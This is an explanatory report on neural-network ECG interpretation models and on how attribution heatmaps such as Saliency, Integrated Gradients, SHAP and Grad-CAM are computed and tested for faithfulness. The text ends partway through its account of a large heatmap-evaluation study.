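# Heatmaps and Other Explanations for Neural Network ECG Models, and Their Effect on Clinicians' Trust

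## What does an ECG model predict, and what is a heatmap meant to add?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's voltage over time, recorded through electrodes on the skin. The recording is cheap and painless and usually lasts ten seconds. Clinicians use it to find disturbed rhythms, heart attacks and many other conditions, and computers have helped interpret it for decades. More recently, researchers have trained deep neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples, to interpret ECGs, including in some ways that no cardiologist can. An AI-ECG model takes a recording and outputs the probability of a diagnosis, or an estimate of some measurement, without giving a reason. To supply one, developers often add a heatmap, which colours the tracing most strongly at the points that a further calculation scores as most important to the prediction.

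### What the tracing shows

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, and the machine combines their voltages into twelve leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from one angle. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) show it in a vertical plane and the six chest leads (V1 to V6) in a horizontal one. A lead's trace rises when the wave of activation travels towards its positive electrode and falls when the wave travels away, so one heartbeat has a different shape in each lead. Lead III is lead II minus lead I, and the three "a" leads are also combinations of I and II, which is why some models take only the other eight leads as input.

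In each normal heartbeat, an electrical wave starts in the upper chambers (the atria), passes through a relay called the atrioventricular (AV) node and spreads through the lower chambers (the ventricles). Heart muscle discharges (depolarises) as the wave reaches it and recharges (repolarises) afterwards.

| Part of the tracing | What happens in the heart | Normal appearance |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | The atria depolarise | Small, upright in most leads |
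| PR interval | The impulse crosses the atria and the AV node | 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms) |
| QRS complex | The ventricles depolarise | Tall and narrow, 80 to 100 ms |
| ST segment | The ventricles stay depolarised | Flat, level with the baseline |
| T wave | The ventricles repolarise | Broad, upright in most leads |

Three conditions recur in this report. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of beating, so the P waves vanish and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals with no pattern. In bundle branch block, one of the two pathways into the ventricles fails and part of the muscle activates late. The QRS complex then lasts 0.12 seconds or more, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's reference sheet *12-lead Diagnostic Criteria for Conduction Defects* (2020). In myocardial infarction (a heart attack), a blocked artery cuts off blood to a region of heart muscle,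 and a classic sign is an ST segment raised by at least 0.1 millivolts in the leads facing that region. Many infarctions don't produce this sign. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) cites a study of 391,208 patients with acute infarction in which the first emergency-department ECG was normal in 30,759, about 8%.

### Software with written rules

The 12SL program, an example of older ECG software, has been on sale since 1980. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (2023) describes how it and the University of Glasgow program reach a diagnosis in three steps. The software first computes a median beat, which is one representative heartbeat for each lead. It then measures that beat, taking a few features, such as heart rate, from the full recording instead. Finally, it derives diagnostic statements from the measurements.

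GE Healthcare publishes the rules for that last step. The program adds "with 1st degree AV block" to a normal rhythm if the PR interval is 210 ms or longer. After ruling out other rhythms, it can report atrial fibrillation if it finds no regular atrial rhythm and the intervals between beats vary by more than 15% of their average, with no organised pattern. One of the rules for right bundle branch block requires a QRS complex longer than 120 ms that also meets several conditions on its shape in specified leads. When the program reports left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber, it adds the name of each criterion met in parentheses. "Sokolow-Lyon", for example, means that the deepest dip in V1 plus the tallest peak in V5 or V6 came to more than 3.5 millivolts in a patient over 30. A doctor who doubts the statement can check it by measuring the printed tracing with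 a ruler.

Philips' *The new generation in ECG interpretation* (2022) describes the same order for the company's DXL algorithm, which takes measurements first and then applies criteria. The paper also requires a physician to review and confirm the result.

The decision rules of 12SL are public but the code that takes the measurements is not, so a doctor can see which number triggered a statement but not how the program calculated it. Readable rules don't guarantee correct answers either. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a count in *Frontiers in Physiology* (2025) that found errors in 39% of automatic interpretations. Still, the older software gives a named measurement that a person can dispute.

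### From 5,000 samples to one probability

A neural network takes the raw voltage as input instead of the named measurements. At 500 samples per second, a ten-second recording gives 5,000 numbers per lead, or 60,000 for all twelve. Recordings with a different length or sampling rate need to be adjusted to fit. *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2022) resampled every ECG to 500 Hz, padded short ones with zeros and cut long ones.

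Most of the networks in this field are one-dimensional convolutional networks, "one-dimensional" because their filters slide along time only. A filter is a short template of weights. At each moment *t* the network multiplies the weights by the voltages under the template, adds up the products over all leads and sets negative results to zero:

h(t) = max(0, b + Σ w(lead, j) · x(lead, t + j))

Here x is the voltage, j counts the samples within the template, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A filter might give a large value wherever the line rises steeply in V1 and falls in V6. The first layer applies many such filters, and the next layer applies filters to their outputs, so later layers respond to combinations of shapes over longer stretches of time.

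Network designs vary. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, used 22 convolutional layers with filters seven samples long, which is 14 ms at 500 Hz, and halved the time resolution every two layers while doubling the number of filters. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021) describes a network with filters 50 samples long, enough for one filter to span both the P wave and the QRS complex. A final layer combines everything into a single score z, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold chosen by the developers, the model reports the condition.

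During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct label for each example and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained this way on 2,322,513 ECGs from a telehealth service in Minas Gerais, Brazil. The network detected six abnormalities, including atrial fibrillation and left and right bundle branch block. On 827 test recordings, it correctly ruled out each abnormality in over 99% of the patients who didn't have it. Its overall scores matched or beat those of cardiology residents, though for most conditions the difference was not statistically significant.

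Most of its mistakes were borderline cases in which the textbook definition depends on an exact cut-off, such as a heart rate slightly above 50 beats per minute that the network labelled as too slow. A rule-based program contains the number 50 explicitly, whereas the network only approximates it through its weights. The 2021 network just described has 1,652,993 weights, and printing them would not explain its predictions to anyone.

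A model's input also limits what an explanation can show. Arends and colleagues gave their models only the median beat, which removes the gaps between beats, so their atrial fibrillation model could not use the irregular rhythm that a doctor would notice first. Architectures are also changing, and two reviews from 2026 disagree on how far. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe transformers, the design behind large language models, as the dominant approach, whereas Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, say that convolutional networks still predominate in the research.

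### Answers that a cardiologist can and cannot check

When a model predicts atrial fibrillation or bundle branch block, a cardiologist can check the prediction against the tracing. Models also predict conditions that doctors don't know how to recognize on an ECG. The most developed example is a reduced ejection fraction, in which the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure this by ultrasound. Shaulian and colleagues report that in 2019 Attia and colleagues trained a network on ECGs and ultrasound results from more than 44,000 patients and tested it on over 52,000. It identified ejection fractions of 35% or less with an AUROC of 0.93. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Attia's group also built a model that uses ECGs recorded in normal rhythm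 to identify people prone to atrial fibrillation.

The same list includes a patient's sex and the other personal and physical traits studied in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* (2023). Other targets, such as high blood potassium, fall in between. High potassium can change the ECG in familiar ways, but the changes are inconsistent and may be absent even when the level is dangerous.

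What a heatmap adds depends on what the model predicts. If the model reports bundle branch block, the cardiologist already knows to measure the QRS complex. Colour on the QRS therefore adds little, while colour anywhere else is a reason to distrust the model, either in that case or in general. If the model reports a low ejection fraction, an ultrasound scan can confirm the result, but textbooks don't describe which wave should indicate it. People most want an explanation in these cases, but the heatmap is the only one available, and a wrong one is hardest to notice because the cardiologist has nothing to compare it with.

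### What people want heatmaps for

The most common purpose of a heatmap is probably to reassure clinicians and regulators that a model behaves sensibly. Arends and colleagues observe that developers often present heatmaps as evidence of this. A clinician might also use a heatmap to catch an error in a single patient's prediction, for instance when it highlights a burst of electrical noise. An auditor can apply the same idea to a whole model, for example by checking whether its predictions of AV block depend on the PR interval, as they should. Researchers also use heatmaps to look for new signs of diseases whose effects on the ECG are not yet understood.

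A heatmap is useful for catching errors, auditing and discovery only if its colour reflects what the network computed. It can reassure people even if it doesn't, as long as it looks right.

A heatmap gives only a location. Arends and colleagues point out that colour on the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or when it ends. Atrial fibrillation is even harder to show because the sign is a missing P wave. The heatmap has to colour the stretch where the P wave would normally be, but a heatmap for normal rhythm could colour the same stretch because the P wave is there. Arends and colleagues rank explanations from level 0, a bare prediction, to level 5, an explanation like an expert's, and they put heatmaps at level 1. The old hypertrophy statement with "Sokolow-Lyon" after it ranks higher on that scale because it names the feature.

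### Four questions to keep apart

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) separate three kinds of evidence in *From signal to bedside*, a letter replying to Arends and colleagues: evidence on the model's performance, on the faithfulness of the explanation and on the effect on clinical decisions. They also warn that visual plausibility is easy to mistake for usefulness, and it should be considered separately from these three.

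*Accuracy* concerns the model alone. Researchers compare its outputs with the true diagnoses, and no heatmap enters into it.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Any test of it must use the model, for example by altering the ECG samples that the heatmap ranks highest and measuring how much the model's performance falls.

*Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with what cardiologists know about the condition. A cardiologist can judge plausibility from the picture without access to the model, so the judgement cannot establish faithfulness.

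*Effect on decisions* concerns what clinicians do, so the relevant comparison is between doctors who see only the prediction and doctors who also see a heatmap. Evidence about predictions alone can't establish this effect. In EAGLE, a randomised trial that Shaulian and colleagues describe, giving primary-care clinicians the model's results increased new diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days, and a heatmap would have to improve on that result.

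The four can easily diverge. An accurate model can have an unfaithful heatmap, and a faithful heatmap can look absurd because the model relies on either a shortcut feature (one that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound link to the disease) or a real sign that cardiologists have not described. The heatmap alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

A heatmap is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a network detects left bundle branch block purely from an inverted T wave in lead V6, which is one of the criteria on the VUMC sheet but also occurs in other conditions. Suppose also that the heatmap method colours the steepest parts of any tracing. The steepest part is nearly always the QRS complex, so the cardiologist sees colour exactly where bundle branch block should show and wrongly concludes that the model has measured the QRS. When a patient's T wave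 is inverted because of poor blood supply, the network raises a false alarm and the heatmap again colours the QRS.

Real methods are less crude than this, but some partly have the same fault. When Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights of their atrial fibrillation model with random numbers, its ability to detect the condition collapsed, yet three of the twelve heatmap methods still produced maps that partly resembled the originals.

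## How is a heatmap computed from an ECG?

An attribution method takes a trained model and one ECG and returns a score for each point of each lead. A full ten-second recording gets 60,000 scores, which the heatmap shows as colours. Depending on the method, a score can measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in voltage, how much a point contributes relative to a reference ECG, or how much the output falls when part of the recording is deleted. Two heatmaps of the same ECG can therefore highlight different waves even when both are calculated correctly.

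A toy model makes the differences easy to see. Its only inputs are the ST elevations x1 and x2 in two leads, measured in millimetres on the printed tracing (1 mm is 0.1 millivolts), and its output is

f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

The output rises with the total elevation until the total reaches 1 mm, and then it stays at 1. If a patient has 2 mm in the first lead and 1 mm in the second, the output is 1, whereas with no elevation it would be 0. A heatmap has to divide that 1 between the two leads. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used functions of this shape to show where simple methods go wrong.

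### Gradients

The oldest method here is Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed for photographs. Close to any given input, a linear function approximates the network, and the weights of that linear function are the network's gradient. Saliency takes their size:

Saliency(lead, t) = |∂f/∂x(lead, t)|

A high score means that a tiny change in the voltage at that point would raise or lower the output a lot. A single backward pass through the network computes all 60,000 gradients. Training uses the same procedure, but computes gradients for the weights instead of the voltages.

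Developers must decide whether f is the network's final score z or the probability p that the logistic function computes from z. The gradient of p equals the gradient of z times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This factor is the same for every point of the ECG, so it doesn't change the pattern of a Saliency heatmap, but it makes the heatmap's scores smaller as the model becomes more certain.

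In the toy model, both gradients are 0 because of what researchers call saturation. The output stops rising once the total reaches 1 mm, and the patient's total is 3 mm, so a slight change in either lead doesn't change the output.

Raw gradients also tend to jump between neighbouring points, which gives the heatmap a speckled look. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed adding random noise to the input n times and averaging the resulting gradients:

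SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x at (x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

On photographs, SmoothGrad produced the clearest heatmaps when σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. The heatmaps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with. The proposed explanation, that the speckle comes from meaningless local fluctuations in the gradient, was a conjecture with some supporting evidence.

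The settings don't automatically carry over to ECGs. If a recording spans 2 millivolts, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, twice the ST elevation that counts as a classic sign of infarction. In the toy model, noise of 1 mm in each lead would push about 8% of the copies below a total of 1 mm, where the gradient is 1, so both leads would score about 0.08. With much less noise, they would score almost 0.

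Guided Backpropagation instead alters the backward pass, setting to zero any negative gradient that reaches one of the network's max(0, ·) steps. The heatmaps are sharper, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method can miss inputs that count against the diagnosis. It also doesn't solve saturation.

Gradient times Input multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point:

Gradient × Input(lead, t) = x(lead, t) · ∂f/∂x(lead, t)

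The reason for multiplying each input by its gradient is clearest in a linear model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, where the product is exactly what that input adds to the output. In the toy model, the product is still 0 for both leads because both gradients are 0.

Multiplying by the voltage lowers the score where the tracing is near zero and raises it where the waves are tall. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the method can never highlight the ball, even if the network correctly identifies it. The same problem can arise in atrial fibrillation, where the P wave is missing. If the tracing runs close to zero in its place, the score there is also close to zero, however much the model depends on that stretch. Arends and colleagues observed that the method shifted colour towards the prominent deflections.

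The scores also depend on which voltage the preprocessing sets to zero. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shifted and scaled each recording to a mean of zero. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) scaled each recording to run from 0 to 1, which puts zero at the lowest voltage. Two models that differ only in this preprocessing could make identical predictions but have different Gradient times Input heatmaps.

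### Comparing with a baseline input

Saturation arises because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the ECG. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline input x′ to the ECG x:

IG(lead, t) = (x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x at (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the computer mixes the baseline and the ECG in a series of proportions, from almost pure baseline to the real ECG. It computes the gradient for each mixture and averages the results. Each point's score is the average gradient at that point multiplied by the difference between the ECG and the baseline there. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 mixtures are usually enough. The scores of all points must add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so developers can easily check whether they used enough mixtures.

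For the toy model, we can use a baseline of no elevation, (0, 0). The mixtures are then (2α, α), with a total elevation of 3α. Both gradients are 1 for the first third of the path, where the total is below 1 mm, and 0 for the rest. The average gradient in each lead is therefore 1/3. Multiplying these averages by the elevations of 2 mm and 1 mm gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1 as they should.

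The choice between z and p matters more for Integrated Gradients than for Saliency. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the path, so the heatmap for the probability p can have a different pattern from the heatmap for the score z.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. The computer runs the network on the ECG and on the baseline and notes how far each unit's value differs between the two runs. At each step h = max(0, u), the method's Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the ratio of the two differences:

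multiplier = Δh / Δu

The computer then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as it would multiply gradients, and multiplies the result by x − x′. In the toy model, u = 1 − x1 − x2 falls from 1 at the baseline to −2 for the patient, while h falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/3. The leads again get 2/3 and 1/3.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that have the same output for every possible input, because its ratios depend on how each network arranges its internal steps. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients takes more computing and can still give misleading results. A related method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, passes the output back through the layers while roughly preserving its total. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original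 form of this method is equivalent to Gradient times Input, apart from a scaling factor.

### Deleting a segment or a lead

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. On an ECG, the region R can be a short segment or a whole lead:

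Occlusion(R) = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

This requires only the network's outputs, so it works even if the developers keep the weights secret. The model must run once per region. If each of twelve leads is divided into 100 pieces of 0.1 seconds, for example, it must run 1,200 times.

The result depends on what replaces the removed part of the signal. A flat line in place of a QRS complex may create two artificial steps and an apparent pause between beats, and the model may respond to those instead of to the loss of the QRS. When Suh and colleagues altered ECGs to test heatmaps, they replaced each window of 16 samples (64 ms in their data) with its average voltage, which erased the fine detail but kept the general shape.

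Occlusion has the same saturation problem as gradients. In the toy model, deleting the first lead leaves 1 mm and deleting the second leaves 2 mm. Either amount is enough for an output of 1, so both leads score 0.

Shapley values solve this by considering every combination of deletions. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. Here the members are M features, such as leads, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their real values:

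φ(i) = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

To compute the Shapley value of feature i, we start from the baseline, restore the features one at a time, and record how much the output rises when feature i returns. We repeat this for every possible order and take the mean. If there are two leads and either one alone raises the output from 0 to 1, the lead restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each lead comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

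Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and a starting value add up to the model's output; a missing feature scores 0; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its score doesn't fall. Their version, SHAP, handles deleted features by averaging the model's output over the values those features might have had.

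The main obstacle to computing Shapley values exactly is the number of combinations. Twelve leads have 4,096, which a computer can work through, but for 60,000 separate samples the number has over 18,000 digits. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual approximations, which include sampling combinations at random, fitting a regression and using the structure of particular kinds of model. Different approximations can produce quite different heatmaps. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) applied four SHAP explainers to the same heartbeat. The two that altered the input directly gave heatmaps with abrupt jumps, and the two that used gradients or DeepLIFT gave smoother ones.

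LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the earlier form of the regression approach. The user cuts the ECG into segments, and the computer makes many copies with random segments switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses each segment's coefficient as its score.

If LIME weights all four on/off combinations of the toy model equally, it gives each lead 1/2, but its linear function then predicts 1.25 for a patient whose actual output is 1. If it puts nearly all the weight on copies close to the original, the coefficients shrink towards 0. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the regression return Shapley values exactly. For a copy with k of the M features switched on, the weight is

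π(k) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. They called this version Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly in those two cases.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | What the score measures in the toy model | Lead 1 (2 mm) | Lead 2 (1 mm) |
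|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Effect of a slight change in this lead | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the output if only this lead loses its elevation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Share of the rise from 0 to 1 as both leads grow from the baseline in proportion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | Average rise when this lead returns, over all orders | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All of these rows are correct. The zeros correctly show a technician that the alarm would survive a loose electrode in either lead. They are useless to a cardiologist who wants to know why the output is 1 rather than 0, because the ST elevation is the entire reason, yet they give it no credit. An answer to the cardiologist's question has to divide the credit between the leads, and there is more than one fair way to do it. Integrated Gradients gives the first lead more because it supplied two of every three units of elevation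 while the output was rising. Shapley values divide the credit equally because each lead would have been enough alone.

A model may instead require elevation in both leads. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to the first lead, whose smaller value sets the output along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values again give each lead 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two methods "somewhat subjective". Occlusion now gives each lead 1, because removing either brings the output to 0, and the scores add up to twice the output.

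A heatmap shows only the scores, so a reader who doesn't know the method can't tell what a blank ST segment means. The model may not use ST elevation, or the patient may have more than enough of it to produce the model's output.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse view of time

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) describes Grad-CAM as the most popular attribution method in ECG research. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for images (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). The calculation works backward from the model's output to a late convolutional layer, usually the last, rather than all the way to the input.

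That layer contains a number of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each the output of one filter over time. For a one-dimensional network whose layer has T time steps, the method first finds the average effect of each map on the score z:

α(k) = (1/T) Σ over t of ∂z/∂A_k(t)

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

Grad-CAM(t) = max(0, Σ over k of α(k) · A_k(t))

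A high value means that the late filters responded strongly at that moment and that stronger responses from them raise the score on average. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero to show only evidence for the diagnosis, so the heatmap never shows signs that count against it.

For photographs, the last layer of a typical network has a grid of 14 by 14 values, which software stretches to the size of the picture. ECG heatmaps are similarly coarse in time. Each time a network halves its time resolution, one step of the next layer covers twice as many samples. If a network does this every two layers, as Arends and colleagues' did, it has halved the resolution five times after ten layers, so one step covers 32 samples, or 64 ms at 500 Hz. After sixteen layers, one step covers 512 ms.

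A normal P wave lasts about 80 ms, the QRS complex 80 ms and the T wave 160 ms, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022). With steps of 64 ms, Grad-CAM can just about separate these waves. With steps of 512 ms it can't, but it might still pick out one abnormal beat among several normal ones. Interpolation hides this difference by drawing a smooth curve through the few values, so the heatmap looks as if it had a value for every sample. Developers can choose an earlier layer to get finer steps, but its filters respond to simpler shapes.

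Many one-dimensional networks also give a single Grad-CAM curve for the whole ECG. Their first layer combines all the leads, so the feature maps have a time axis but no lead axis, and Grad-CAM cannot compute separate values for V1 and V6, for example. If the developers draw that curve over all twelve leads, every lead has the same colours at the same moments. A reader could easily conclude that the model found something in every lead, when it may have used only one. A network that processes each lead separately until a late layer would avoid this problem.

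Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM curve by the Guided Backpropagation scores, which differ between leads and between samples. The detail this restores comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation and has that method's faults.

### Which ECG contains no signal?

For photographs, the usual baseline input is a black image. It shows no objects and most networks give it a score near zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend both properties in a baseline. The obvious equivalent for an ECG is a flat line at zero volts.

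But a flat line is not a neutral baseline. Getnet and colleagues point out that no physiological condition makes every sample of an ECG zero. A flat line in all leads would mean that the heart had no electrical activity or, more probably, that the electrodes had come off. A training set is unlikely to contain many such recordings, so the model's output for one is hard to predict. One of the nine conditions in Arends and colleagues' study was low QRS voltage, and a model for that condition might well give a flat line a probability near 1. If so, the scores for a patient who has low voltage would have to add up to about 0, because the model would already have given the baseline the same diagnosis.

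A flat baseline also doesn't solve the problem of the missing P wave. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply by x − x′, the difference between the ECG and the baseline. Where a P wave is absent, the ECG is also nearly flat, so the score is close to 0. If the baseline is a normal ECG, the difference at that point is an entire P wave, so the heatmap can show colour where the wave is missing.

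A normal ECG used as the baseline has to be aligned in time with the patient's ECG. If the baseline's QRS complex falls on the patient's T wave, x − x′ is large at both and the heatmap shows mostly the mismatch. Getnet and colleagues addressed this in a study of wearable ECGs. Their model used three leads to recognise which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person was doing, with 98.5% accuracy on data from 54 people. They used an ECG recorded while sitting as the baseline. They shifted it by every possible number of samples within one heartbeat, and for each shift they multiplied it point by point with the new recording and summed the products. They kept the shift with the largest sum and then ran Integrated Gradients as usual.

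To make the result readable, Getnet and colleagues divided the time from one R peak (the tall spike of the QRS complex) to the next into four equal parts, which correspond roughly to the ST segment, T wave, P wave and PR segment. They then combined the scores in each part. The parts with the T and P waves almost always scored highest, and the QRS complex scored low. They attribute this to exercise changing the QRS least.

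That explanation is plausible, but the method itself favours the result. It aligns the sitting QRS with the exercising QRS and multiplies by the difference between them, so a wave that looks the same in both recordings must score low, even if the model's output is very sensitive to it. The heatmap therefore shows which *changes from rest* the model used, which is reasonable to want in this case but differs from showing which waves it used. The four equal parts are also only approximate labels, because the intervals between waves don't all shrink by the same proportion as the heart speeds up.

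Hospital patients often have no earlier normal ECG to use as a baseline. One alternative is to use many baselines, such as a sample of normal ECGs from other people, and average the scores. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that do this: Expected Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT. The scores then add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the baselines. GradientSHAP, one of the twelve methods Arends and colleagues included, works on the same principle as Expected Gradients. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary recording, but the developers still choose the group. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Scores averaged over healthy young adults explain how the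 patient differs from that group, while scores averaged over all patients in a cardiology ward explain how the patient differs from the rest of the ward.

Timing is less of a problem for models that take only the median beat as input, because an average normal beat can serve as the baseline with little or no shifting.

### Repeated beats and overlapping leads

In the toy model, either lead could replace the other. Real ECGs also contain a lot of redundant information. A ten-second recording at 60 beats per minute contains about ten heartbeats, and in bundle branch block nearly all of them may show the same wide QRS complex. Deleting one complex leaves the others to support the diagnosis, so the model's output may hardly change. Occlusion would then give every QRS complex a score near 0. Deleting the QRS complexes from all ten beats at once is a better test of whether the model depends on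 them.

A rhythm diagnosis can depend on a pattern across several beats, such as the irregular spacing in atrial fibrillation, which no single sample contains. A heatmap can colour the R peaks, whose positions define the spacing, or the gaps between them, but neither shows that the irregularity affected the model's output.

Leads also contain overlapping information. Because lead III is always lead II minus lead I, a model could use lead III directly or subtract lead I from lead II. Two models that differed only in this way would give the same prediction for every real ECG, but the Saliency heatmap of one would colour lead III and that of the other would colour leads I and II. Neither heatmap would be wrong about its model, but a cardiologist who concluded from the first heatmap that lead III is medically more informative than lead II would be mistaken. An eight-lead input removes this exact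 duplication, but neighbouring chest leads still resemble one another.

The same overlap causes problems for any method that deletes a lead. If lead I is made flat while leads II and III keep their voltages, the result is a combination that no working ECG machine could have recorded. The model's reaction to such an input may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real patients. Lundberg and Lee's full definition of SHAP avoids this in principle by filling in a deleted feature with values that fit the remaining ones. The common approximations assume that features are independent, which is false for ECG leads.

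### From scores to colours

Once the scores exist, someone has to turn them into a picture, and here the developers make several more choices.

Some methods give negative scores to points that lowered the output. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a normal P wave that counts against atrial fibrillation gets the same colour as an irregular interval that counts for it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for a large collection of varied photographs, but stressed that the best choice depends on the data. Suh and colleagues tested both options for each of eleven methods and reported whichever did better, which was raw values for Grad-CAM, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and absolute values for the other eight.

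To turn scores into colours, software usually needs a maximum value for the strongest colour. If it uses each ECG's own highest score, every heatmap contains some deep red, even if all the patient's scores are tiny. A common scale for all patients would show the difference but leave many heatmaps pale. A few extreme scores can also make the others hard to tell apart, so Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping scores at the 99th percentile. On an ECG with 60,000 scores, this gives the top 600 the same colour. Scaling each lead separately makes a lead that the model barely uses look as important as the one it depends on most.

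Heatmaps have no common colour code, so a doctor familiar with one may misread another. In the example heatmap that Beck and John showed to medical professionals, red marked the segments that contributed strongly and green marked those of little relevance. In Sundararajan and colleagues' heatmap of a retina, green marked evidence for the diagnosis and red marked evidence against it.

Before comparing heatmaps with one another, Arends and colleagues smoothed them with a filter that fits a curve to 31 samples at a time. At 500 Hz, that is 62 ms, most of the width of a normal QRS complex. Such a filter removes speckle and makes peaks easier to compare, but it can also spread colour from the end of the QRS into the start of the ST segment, two places a cardiologist would interpret very differently.

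A heatmap over ten seconds shows whether the model responded to every beat or to a single odd one, but it is long and hard to read. Wagner and colleagues took the stretch from 300 ms before each R peak to 500 ms after it, from both the ECG and its heatmap scores, and combined these pieces into one representative beat. They could then average the heatmaps of many patients with the same condition. They also trained a second network to label 24 parts of the heartbeat, so that they could report one number for each part in each lead. These summaries protect the reader from being misled by a single example. However, they hide isolated premature beats and irregular rhythms, which Wagner and colleagues' models could have used because, unlike those of Arends and colleagues, they took in several beats at once.

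Summarizing scores by wave also requires choosing whether to add them up or average them within each wave. A T wave lasts about twice as long as a QRS complex, according to Ayano and colleagues' figures. If every sample in both has the same score, adding makes the T wave look about twice as important, while averaging makes them look equally important.

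## Do heatmaps reflect what the model uses?

A network's weights don't directly show which waves it uses, so researchers have no correct heatmap to compare against. Instead, they change the attribution method, the network or the ECG and measure how the heatmap or the prediction changes. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a systematic review of cardiology studies by Salih and colleagues, in which 43% of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and 11% used quantitative measures.

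*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that "faithfulness" also covers several measurements that are not equivalent. One is completeness, which requires a method's scores to add up to the correct total. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by construction, but a method could pass this test and still assign its scores to the wrong waves.

Arends and colleagues ran four more informative tests on one large set of models. They took 873,710 median-beat ECGs from 192,257 patients in the archive of the University Medical Center Utrecht. They chose nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, slow and fast sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree AV block, right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy. The labels came from the 12SL program, or from a physician who had corrected its output. They trained ten yes-or-no networks for each diagnosis,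 90 in total, and applied twelve attribution methods to 1,351 test ECGs from 250 patients. The experiments produced more than 1.5 million heatmaps.

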